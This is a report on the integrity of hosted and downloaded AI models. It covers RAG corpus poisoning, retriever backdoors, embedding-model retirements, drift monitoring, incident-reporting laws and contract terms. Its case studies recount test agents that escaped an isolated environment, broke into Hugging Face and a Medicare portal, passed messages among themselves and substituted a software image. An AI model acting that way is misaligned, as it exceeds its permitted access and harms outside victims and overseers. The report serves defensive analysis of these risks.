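*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) planted five passages per query against bge-small, a small relative of bge-m3. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, nDCG (a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1) fell from 0.713 to 0.269, and planted text reached the top ten results for every query. The attacker must guess the queries for this to work. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) planted fewer documents in total, 10 or 50 among millions, and found that success varied greatly between retrievers.

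Defences against poisoning help, but they can make retrieval less accurate. In *RAGuard* (2026), poisoning 10% of a collection cut the share of correct passages in the top five from 0.282 to 0.259. Training the retriever to resist planted passages raised the share to 0.319 but left an attack success rate of 7.2%. Adding a filter that removes one influential passage from suspicious queries cut the measured attack success rate to zero. When 30% of the collection was poisoned, the filter lowered the trained retriever's score from 0.318 to 0.274.

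The two kinds of attack also work together. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) combines a backdoored retriever with ten insecure code samples, less than 0.05% of the collection, and reports substantial success even with a single sample. Verifying the model would have blocked a backdoor added by an outsider, but keeping out the planted code requires control over who can add documents.

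### What hosted providers say about versions and retirement

Providers of hosted embedding models write more about withdrawals than about silent changes. Cohere's *Deprecations* page says that "legacy" models no longer receive updates. This implies that active models may, but the page does not say whether an update can change the vectors. OpenAI gives many of its chat models dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its embedding model text-embedding-3-small has no date in its name.

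OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It notifies active users by email and adds a shutdown date that software can read. Notice can also depend on who resells the model. According to Oracle's *Cohere Embed Multilingual 3* page, pay-as-you-go access may end one month after the first replacement appears, while customers with dedicated hosting get at least six months.

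Google's retirement dates for text-embedding-004 were confusing. In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer described an email telling users to upgrade by the end of October 2025, a Google Cloud page with no retirement date, and a Google blog post giving the date as January 2026. On 3 December 2025, Google announced the exact date for its Gemini API. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists the same model until April 2027.

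| Embedding model | Service | Notice or change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-004 | Gemini API | Exact date announced on 3 December 2025 | Shut down on 14 January 2026, 42 days later |
| text-embedding-004 | Google Cloud | Retirement listed for 1 April 2027 | More than 14 months of extra service |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Gemini API | Earliest possible shutdown listed as 14 July 2026 | No shutdown in Google's release notes by mid-October 2026 |
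| Three Embed v2.0 models | Cohere | Cohere's page gives no announcement date | Retired on 4 April 2026 |
| text-embedding-3-small | OpenAI | An email in April 2026 announced its retirement | OpenAI said the email was a mistake |

When the Gemini API stopped serving text-embedding-004, customers who had not switched models began to get "not found" errors. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a February reply apologised and recommended gemini-embedding-001. By June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* page was recommending that customers replace gemini-embedding-001 with gemini-embedding-2, which is incompatible with it. Customers who followed the February advice may have to re-embed everything a second time.

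OpenAI's false alarm had a similar effect. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a developer asked the company to release the weights so that existing systems could keep working. Publishing retired embedding models would let customers keep their indexes and run the old model for queries.

In October 2026, Google was automatically sending requests for some retired chat models to their successors, which keeps an application running. If a provider did this with an incompatible embedding model, requests would still succeed but every search would go wrong, so returning an error would be safer. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview on 6 November 2026, but the replacement uses the same embedding space, so customers did not have to re-embed anything.

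### What re-embedding costs

Re-embedding ten million passages of 500 tokens each means processing 5 billion tokens. LLM Gateway's *Gemini Embedding 2* page lists Google's newer model at $0.20 per million tokens, so the job would cost $1,000, or $500 at Google's half-price rate for batch jobs that can wait. At the prices in CloudPrice's *gemini embedding 2 preview* comparison, the same job would cost $600 with Cohere's Embed 4 and $100 with Voyage 4 Lite.

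For most companies, the work around the re-embedding job is the larger burden. At an illustrative limit of one million tokens per minute, the job would take about three and a half days. The new vectors, at 3,072 numbers of four bytes each, would take up about 123 GB, and the old index has to stay in service until the new one is ready. The company then has to test its searches again and reset any score thresholds. It also needs the original text, because it cannot re-embed from the old vectors alone.

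### A record for each index

An index should have its own record, since the model's signature doesn't cover how a company used the model. The entries below are invented, except for the properties of Google's model. The downloaded model is the support-search model, whose digest began 9e41.

| Field | Index made with a downloaded model | Index made with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and revision | support-search-embed, revision 3 | gemini-embedding-2, through the Gemini API |
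| Digest or provider version | Root digest 9e41 | No digest available; any version the service returns |
| Tokenizer | Digest 2ab8 | The provider's own; limit of 8,192 tokens per input |
| Chunking (how the company cuts documents into passages) | 500 tokens, with 50 shared between neighbours | The same |
| Text added before embedding | None | Google's formats for documents and for search queries |
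| Size and normalisation | 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1 | 3,072 numbers, scaled to length 1 by Google |
| Model for queries | The same model | The same model |
| Dates | First batch 9 November; latest 2 December | First batch 9 November; latest 2 December |
| Documents | Digest of the list of passages | Digest of the list of passages |

The record should date each batch, because most indexes grow. If a provider discloses that an intruder altered its model from a Monday to a Thursday, the company can re-embed only the passages it processed on those days. The query model has its own row because a company may use Embed 5 Pro for documents and Embed 5 Fast for queries, or put a converter in front of an old index. The company can sign the record as an attestation with the index as its subject and the model among its inputs.

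### Re-embedding 1,000 reference texts

A hosted embedding model is easier to check than a hosted chat model. The same text should give almost the same vector every time, so a customer does not need hundreds of answers to see a pattern. The customer can keep its own reference and repeat the measurement:

1. When building the index, choose 1,000 texts, including real user queries, and store them with their vectors where the search system cannot change them.
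2. Re-embed them every day with exactly the same settings.
3. For each text, compute the distance d = 1 − cosine similarity between the stored vector and the new one.
4. Raise an alarm if the distances exceed those of harmless variation.

At 500 tokens per text and $0.20 per million tokens, a daily run costs 10 cents, or $36.50 a year. If the provider switched to an incompatible version, nearly every distance would jump at once. In the two-number example, rotating the vectors a quarter turn gives d = 1 for every text.

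The distances are seldom exactly zero, because rounding varies with hardware and batch size, so the customer should measure this variation before setting a threshold. Suppose it does 30 trial runs over several weeks, which gives 30,000 distances, and sets the threshold at the value that one distance in 1,000 exceeds. On a normal day, about one of the 1,000 texts will exceed it, so an alarm triggered by a single text would go off on about 63% of days. If the alarm requires at least six texts over the threshold, and the texts vary independently, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,700 daily runs, or every four to five years.

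If the provider moves to new chips, the texts' embeddings could all shift together rather than independently. The trial runs should include such changes where possible, and a customer who cannot control the hardware should expect to investigate a few alarms caused by harmless changes.

The threshold also limits the damage an undetected change can do to ordinary searches. For vectors of length 1, a text's vector at distance d from its original has moved by √(2d). If the threshold is 0.0001, the vector of a text below it has moved by at most 0.014, so the text's score for any fixed query has changed by at most that much. The customer can check how often the scores of its top two search results differ by less than 0.014.

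A dishonest host could recognise a fixed set of texts, as resellers can recognise test questions, and return saved vectors. So on each run the customer can also re-embed 1,000 passages drawn at random from the live index and compare the results with the stored vectors. This would also reveal widespread changes to the stored vectors, but not planted documents, whose vectors are correct.

The most serious gap is a backdoor that acts only on trigger texts. If the model already had the backdoor when the company built its index, the reference vectors came from the backdoored model and every later run will match them. If an attacker swaps the model afterwards, retraining like that done by Xu and colleagues would probably move ordinary vectors by more than rounding does, though they measured answer quality and not this distance. A careful attacker might keep ordinary vectors almost unchanged, so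 that only the vectors of texts containing the trigger would move noticeably.

The reference texts might include some of those by chance. "Author" occurred naturally in 8 of 1,000 questions in one of Xu and colleagues' test sets and in 30 of 1,000 in another. But a trigger that occurs in one text in 10,000 would be missing from a set of 1,000 about 90% of the time. A rule that requires six texts to move past the threshold could miss two that moved a long way, so the customer also needs an alarm for any single text that moves by, say, 100 times the threshold.

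Checking a downloaded model's signed digest every time it loads would catch a later swap, even one that left the vectors for ordinary text unchanged. The reference texts therefore matter most for hosted models, where the customer otherwise relies on the provider's notice of changes. Neither check would expose a backdoor that was there from the start. To look for one, a company with much at stake could index the same documents with an unrelated publisher's model, run its real queries through both, and have someone review the queries whose results differ most. For the ten-million-passage collection, the second set of vectors would cost about as much as one re-embedding.

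## When must a provider report an incident, and how quickly have customers been told?

A company can limit its re-embedding to the days when a hosted model was faulty only if the provider finds the fault and discloses the dates, either by choice or because the law requires it.

### The duties in December 2026

The table covers the EU and US rules most likely to apply to a company that trains, hosts or resells models. The reporting deadline usually runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, not from when it happens.

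| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | A company that decides how personal data are used (a controller) | The data protection authority; also the people concerned if the risk to them is high | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after awareness; the people concerned without undue delay |
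| GDPR | A company that handles the data for a controller (a processor) | The controller, which is its customer | Any breach of personal data | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential services | Medium and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies | The national cyber authority or response team; users of the service "where appropriate" | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
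| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their supervisor; clients whose financial interests suffer | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classing it as major and at most 24 hours after awareness, then an update in 72 hours and a final report within a month |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | The national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
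| AI Act (EU), with its code of practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SEC disclosure rule (US) | Companies listed on US stock markets | Investors, in a public filing | A material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |
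| US banking regulators' incident rule | Banks | Their federal regulator | An incident that seriously disrupts the bank | 36 hours after determining that it happened |
| US banking regulators' incident rule | Companies that provide services to banks | Each affected bank | An incident likely to disrupt or degrade the service for four hours or more | As soon as possible |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | Operators in critical sectors | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, from the date CISA's implementing rule takes effect |
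| California's frontier-model law | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The state | A safety incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. The AI Act sets a 15-day reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring software. That duty has little practical effect yet, because an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

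The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline still applies, although the EU's member states want to relax it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. Companies would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Commission had proposed a single EU-level place to report incidents under several laws, but the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council prefers one entry point in each country. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

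### Who would hear about an altered model

Most of these reports go to an authority, which may never pass them on. No rule in the table gives an ordinary business customer a deadline in hours that it could hold a model provider to. A GDPR processor must tell its customer "without undue delay", a company serving US banks must tell them "as soon as possible", and the Cyber Resilience Act sets no number of hours for telling users. Under NIS2, the provider judges whether telling its customers is appropriate.

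DORA comes closest to requiring providers to notify customers, and does so through contracts. A bank that relies on an outside technology supplier for an important function must write the supplier's reporting duties into the contract. This gives the bank, as a customer, a right to be notified, so an engineering firm that buys the same service on standard terms may have less protection.

Few of the rules fit an altered model. Take the pump example, in which an intruder edited a hosted model's chat template.

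- The GDPR would not apply, because nobody has touched personal data.
- NIS2 might. The EU's detailed rules for cloud companies count an incident as significant if a suspected attacker has compromised the integrity of data related to the service. A chat template seems to qualify, provided that the model company counts as a cloud provider.
- The Cyber Resilience Act would fit better if the model came inside a software product, since it covers online services only when they are part of a product.
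- The code of practice would give a company that signed it five days to tell the AI Office if the breach was serious. It would not require the company to tell the engineering firm.
- The SEC rule would require a filing only if the incident mattered to investors.

The list of critical safety incidents in California's law includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but only if the modification results in death or bodily injury. An altered model that gave slanted advice about pumps would not count, and neither would a theft of weights that had not yet led to death or injury. A chat template is not part of the weights, so tampering with one would not count as modifying them.

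The engineering firm would therefore most likely hear about the edit through NIS2's duty to tell users where appropriate, or not at all. A contract can require the provider to tell customers, as GSA's clause partly does for US agencies. Without such a term, the law gives most other customers little right to be told.

### The Hugging Face breach as a notification case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face is the largest distributor of open-weight models, so users had to ask whether the models they had downloaded were still the ones publishers had uploaded. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had something to disclose, but each knew only part of what had happened.

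| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Responders trace it to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that its agents have taken over an internal software store, rebuilds the store and resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing who was responsible |
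| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline, and OpenAI adds that its models also used four accounts on other services |

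Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It appeared on a Thursday and said that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the public notice came quickly, within about three days of detection. The company was still checking whether customers' data were affected, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This early notice was useful because it separated what the company knew from what it was still checking and gave customers something to do. However, it was a blog post that customers had to find for themselves, and a reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed for future security notices.

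OpenAI was also quick once it understood what had happened. Its later technical report dates the alert to 19 July and the message to Hugging Face to the next day. It is harder to say whether the company should have understood sooner. In the 27 June case, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise of the software store and told its vendor about the flaw within a day, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had been passing messages to one another. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

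No reporting deadline would have closed that gap, because on 5 July the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI had no victim there to notify. Pausing the tests would have helped more than any notice.

Hugging Face's post may have helped in another way, because it prompted OpenAI to make contact on 17 July, though only as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Both companies could then see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

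The first attribution left out facts that customers needed. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the company did not say what data the models had reached or how long they had access. Eight days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still listed when OpenAI realised its role as unknown. The technical report eventually gave that time.

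### How could a user have checked the models?

In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and had verified that its own published software was clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, relays the fuller findings that the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

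Those findings are credible, since the agents were seeking test answers and had no reason to plant backdoors, and Hugging Face worked with outside investigators. But the findings cover only the records that the investigators examined. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a statement that nobody shipped an unauthorised package does not mean that nobody could have. OpenAI reported that the agents held credentials with write access to 14 users' accounts, so they could have replaced files there as if they were the owners.

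A user could have checked a model in several ways without relying on Hugging Face's word, depending on what the user and the publisher had done beforehand.

| What the user had | What the user could do after 16 July | How much it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's signature and the publisher's identity from another source | Verify the downloaded folder | That the files are the publisher's, even if the intruder controlled the hub |
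| A digest of each file, saved before 11 July | Download the files again and compare | That nothing has changed since the user's first download |
| Only the version (commit) identifier, saved before 11 July | Download that version and hash its files against the digests it records | Nearly the same, because the identifier depends on the contents |
| Nothing saved, but the same model on another site | Compare the two copies | That the copies agree, which is good evidence if the publisher uploaded both |
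| Nothing saved and no other copy | Look for changes dated 11 to 13 July in the model's public history and ask the publisher about them | Little against an intruder who could rewrite the history |

Many people probably fell into the last row, since signing on Hugging Face is voluntary and outsiders can seldom rebuild a quantised file.

Hugging Face could make this check routine. Suppose it holds 3.27 million public model repositories with 20 files each, or about 65 million files. Each night it could arrange the files' digests in a tree, as a transparency log does, and publish the 32-byte root in a log run by someone else. After an intrusion, a user could ask for proof that a file was in the tree on 10 July. The proof would need about 26 digests, less than a kilobyte, and would let users verify for themselves that the intruder had not changed the file.

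OpenAI's report records one successful substitution, of a software image rather than a model. In OpenAI's own research systems, agents got an image of their own stored under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any job loaded it. A job that requested the image by its digest instead of its name would have rejected the substitute. No customer data were involved, and few of the rules in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell its customers about such an event.

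### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' earlier behaviour and found an intrusion that nobody had noticed. During an internal test, an agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregated figures and no patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

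*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out unusually exact times from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, all in Australian time. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

The intrusion went undetected for 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to give notice. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days instead of 83 because it starts on 18 June, the date in time zones west of Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". That explains some of the days, but the email was short. It described what the model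 had done and offered a briefing, and OpenAI could have sent most of that much earlier while it kept checking.

The delay continued after OpenAI sent its email. The message went to a mailbox for public reports of suspected vulnerabilities, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email, and the public learned of it 14 days after. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, as Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

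Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer, so no contract governed the notice, and no law did either. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to tell their agents' victims, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Albanese promised such a law as part of a bill planned for 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the government's review as recommending only that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

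### Mixpanel and the customers of a customer

The Mixpanel case of November 2025 shows how delays build up when an incident happens at a provider's own supplier. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how developers used its website. An attacker copied a Mixpanel dataset that contained names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts, passwords or keys.

Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says that the company detected the attack on 8 November. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), Mixpanel told OpenAI shortly afterwards that something had happened. It did not hand over the affected dataset until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice and began contacting users the next day, 18 days after Mixpanel detected the attack. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*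 notes that Mixpanel made its own public statement on 27 November, a day after OpenAI's.

In this case nearly all the known delay came after discovery. OpenAI could have sent a vaguer warning as soon as it heard from Mixpanel, but it could not have said whose data the attacker had taken. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) does not give the date of Mixpanel's first message, so outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI knew before it told its customers. That date also matters legally because, under European guidance on the GDPR, a controller normally becomes aware of a breach at its processor when the processor informs it, and the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from then.

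OpenAI's first notice also slightly misstated whom the breach affected. It named only users of its developer service, and a correction on 19 December added some ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it had notified all of them directly in the original round, so probably nobody missed a warning because of the error.

### Claude's misrouted requests

The incidents so far involved human or AI intruders. A provider's own mistakes can change the answers customers get from a hosted model just as much. On 17 September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three overlapping faults that had lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers during August and early September.

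The first fault began on 5 August and sent a small share of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could read longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it misdirected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two faults appeared in late August and corrupted the way some servers picked the next word. Customers complained, but Anthropic's own tests had not shown the problem, and it looked like ordinary variation because the symptoms differed across hardware.

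Anthropic undid one of the faults on 2 September, so it knew of that one by then. It posted short notices on its status page, then published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. Nobody had broken in, the service had stayed up and no personal data had leaked, so neither the incident rules in the table nor an ordinary uptime credit would have applied. Anthropic explained the faults voluntarily and dated each one, which let customers narrow their reviews to the right weeks.

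A customer running a fixed set of test questions might have noticed the trouble earlier, but not easily. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a daily run of 100 questions will miss it on about 37% of days. When one question is affected, the customer sees a single odd answer.

### Would deadlines have helped?

Those who favour deadlines believe that providers withhold bad news until someone forces them to disclose it. Others reply that a provider cannot report an incident it has not found, and that late detection causes most of the harm. In the cases, part of the total delay came from late detection and part from late disclosure.

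| Incident | Time before discovery | Discovery to notice | Earlier notice under a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, reported by Hugging Face | 2 to 4 days | About 1 to 3 days | None |
| The same intrusion, reported by OpenAI | 8 days | 1 day to Hugging Face, 2 to the public | None |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | 26 days |
| Mixpanel, to OpenAI's users | Not published | 18 days | 12 days, if Mixpanel and OpenAI each had 72 hours |
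| Claude faults | Up to 28 days | At least 15 days | At least 12 days for the full explanation |

Detection accounted for about two-thirds of the delay in the Medicare case and up to two-thirds in the Claude case. On those figures, the sceptics are right that better monitoring would save more time than any deadline, but a deadline would still have brought forward three of the five notices by 12 to 26 days. That is a long time for a customer that acts on a model's answers every day. The dates also depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face about the July intrusion took one day, but it would have taken 23 if discovery were dated from the alert of 27 June.

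These five notices are a poor sample for measuring the effect of deadlines, because the table leaves out any incident that a provider kept secret. Some of the companies also gave notice quickly without a clear legal deadline, perhaps because the news was about to come out anyway.

A legal duty to report does not always produce prompt notice. Australian agencies must assess a suspected breach of personal data, normally within 30 days, and then notify the privacy regulator as soon as practicable. An audit of Services Australia, the victim in the Medicare case, examined 165 breaches that the agency had reported between mid-2018 and mid-2025. In 117 of them (71%), the agency reported 50 or more days after it became aware, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency already knew of these breaches, so slow detection cannot fully explain the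 delays. The duty may have been too loose, or the agency may have expected no penalty for ignoring it.

A strict deadline can also make detection worse. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because it chose to search its old test runs. If every discovery started a 72-hour deadline backed by a heavy fine, a company might search less. Rules that start the clock when a company "determines" that something happened, such as the SEC and New York rules, have a related weakness, because the company controls when it makes that determination. NIS2 handles this better than most by requiring a brief early warning within 24 hours and leaving the explanation for later.

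### Data that would settle it

The argument could be settled with four dates for each incident: when it began, when the provider's systems or staff first detected a sign of it, when the provider concluded that it was real, and when the customer was notified. Of the cases here, only OpenAI's account of the July intrusion gives all four, and producing them took a technical report and a great deal of public pressure. Authorities already hold many such dates. In Australia, businesses and government reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Publishing the dates without the companies' names would be enough to settle the argument.

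One useful comparison would be between the notices that software makers sent users before and after 11 September 2026, when the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began. If the Act works, the time from discovery to notice should fall, while the time before discovery stays about the same.

If the EU adopts the Council's 96-hour deadline, the GDPR may supply another test of whether deadlines determine how quickly companies report. They do if companies now report at around 70 hours and later drift towards 95, but not if companies keep reporting at the same speed.

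The most convincing comparison would use a single incident at a provider that serves both banks and other businesses. DORA requires the banks' contracts to include reporting duties, while the other customers' contracts may have none. Since the provider would detect the fault at the same time for both groups, any difference in when they receive notice would come from the reporting duties.

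## What incident and vulnerability terms should a provider contract contain?

The law rarely requires a model provider to warn business customers about an altered model, so a buyer that wants a warning needs to require it in the contract. The provider owes notice only of what the contract defines as an incident, which is often just a personal data breach. Under the GDPR, that means a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. An intruder who edits a chat template or copies a signing key causes none of these. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that attackers who exploit AI components could degrade a system's functions, run malicious code or expose training data.

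LexBlog points out that "data incident", "data breach" and "notifiable data breach" can trigger very different duties and rights to reimbursement. A contract is safer if it uses one defined term, such as "reportable incident", and lists the events it covers.

### Which events to report

| Event | Why the customer needs notice | The provider's best objection | A limit that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
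| An outsider or unauthorised employee gets the customer's prompts, outputs or stored vectors | The customer may have to warn regulators and the people concerned | Some cases are trivial, such as an employee opening the wrong file | Report harmless internal errors in a quarterly summary |
| Someone alters the weights or the serving path (the software and settings between a request and the weights) without authority | Answers from that period may be wrong | Engineers change the serving path every day | Count only changes that the provider did not approve |
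| Someone copies or misuses a key that signs models | The customer's checks would accept a forged model | An announcement tells the thief to act quickly | Let the provider cancel the key first, within the notice deadline |
| The service runs a different model, or a more heavily quantised copy, from the one agreed | The customer tested something else | Brief routing errors happen often | Report deliberate swaps, and errors that affect over 1% of requests in any hour |
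| An incident at an upstream supplier may affect the model or the data | The customer has no contract with that supplier | The provider knows only what the supplier discloses | Require the provider to pass on what it receives |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the service or in software the provider supplies | The customer may be the next target | The provider may not know whom the attackers chose | Require notice of the exploitation, even without a list of victims |

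The fourth event would have covered Claude's misrouted requests, which involved no intruder.

The contract also has to define the model. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends a definition that covers versions and update mechanisms and states whether other customers share the model. To cover integrity incidents, the definition should also name the tokenizer, chat template, adapters, numerical precision and any instructions the provider adds. Otherwise, if an intruder rewrote the chat template, the provider could truthfully report that "the model" was unchanged.

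Lawyers have suggested going further for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises the parties to consider defining security incidents to include prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads), tampering with an agent's memory, and behaviour that departs from what users expect. It also raises the question of whether an agent that misbehaves without an attacker has caused a security incident, shown a product defect or reached a limit of the technology. A provider can fairly object that people attempt prompt injection constantly, so the contract can count only attempts that reach data or cause an action the customer did not authorise.

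### Working back from the customer's deadline

Suppose a customer must send its regulator an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours, as under NIS2. If the customer hasn't noticed the incident itself, both periods would normally start when the provider notifies it. A slow provider therefore wouldn't make the customer miss the deadlines, but the customer would keep relying on bad answers until it was notified.

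The situation is worse if the customer notices a problem before the provider reports it. In the table below, the provider finds an altered chat template at hour 0. At hour 6, the customer's staff see slanted answers and conclude that they have a significant incident.

| Hours since the provider's discovery | Provider has 72 hours to give notice | Provider has 12 hours to give notice |
|---|---|---|
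| 6 | The customer's 24 hours begin | The customer's 24 hours begin |
| 12 | The customer searches its own software for the cause | The provider names the model and the likely dates; the customer stops using it |
| 30 | Early warning due; the customer can describe only symptoms | Early warning due; the customer has had the cause for 18 hours |
| 60 | The customer is still searching | The provider's fuller notice arrives |
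| 72 | The provider's notice arrives, 42 hours after the early warning was due | |
| 78 | Fuller notice to the regulator due, with 6 hours to use the provider's facts | Fuller notice due, with 18 hours to use them |

The 12-hour figure assumes that a customer would have 24 hours in total if it noticed the trouble when the provider did. The customer might need four hours to find which applications use the model, four to estimate the damage, and four to write and approve the warning, so the provider's notice would have to arrive by hour 12. A sample clause in *Cybersecurity Contracts* (2020) already gives suppliers 12 hours to report a "confirmed or reasonably suspected" incident. It requires both a written message with a read receipt and a telephone call to a line the customer staffs around the clock. A call would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's email sat unread for almost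 36 hours.

Providers can object that a notice after 12 hours will contain little and may be wrong, and that it starts every customer's own legal deadlines. European financial regulators already accept early reports that are incomplete and may need correcting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which sets out what banks must report under DORA, limits the first notification to the most significant information, to avoid burdening a firm that is handling the incident. It has a field for downgrading an incident that turned out not to be major. It leaves the date and time of the incident for the second report, and the root cause for the last.

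A provider contract can use the same three stages:

1. A provisional notice within 12 hours of discovery.
2. A fuller notice within 48 hours of the provisional one, and an update whenever an important fact changes.
3. A final report within 21 days of the provisional notice. If the provider still does not know the cause, it gives the date of its next report.

A final report by then leaves the customer more than a week before its own one-month report is due.

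The contract needs to define "discovery", because otherwise a provider could choose when the 12 hours begin by choosing when to confirm an incident. The contract could start the 12 hours when the provider's staff have reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable incident has happened. This standard requires less than confirmation but more than suspicion, so a provider with 40 unusual events a year would not have to report all of them. If the parties disagree about a particular case, the provider's records of when it opened an investigation would be the best evidence.

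### What the notices should contain

| Item | What the customer can do with it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version, and the service through which customers reached it | Find the affected applications and search indexes | Provisional notice |
| Earliest possible start and latest possible end, with the time zone | Limit the review, or the re-embedding, to those days | Provisional notice, as an estimate |
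| Regions | Find out which offices and regulators the incident concerns | Provisional notice |
| What the customer should do now | Switch model, replace access keys or wait | Provisional notice |
| Digests of the files that should have run and of those that did run | Compare them with signed releases and its own records | Fuller notice |
| The customer's affected requests, by identifier | Review those answers and no others | Fuller notice |
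| Known effects on answers or vectors, including "none found", and the tests behind that finding | Decide how much to review | Fuller notice |
| Which logs the provider has preserved, and until when | Ask for evidence before the provider deletes it | Fuller notice |
| Cause, and steps against a repeat | Decide whether to stay | Final report |

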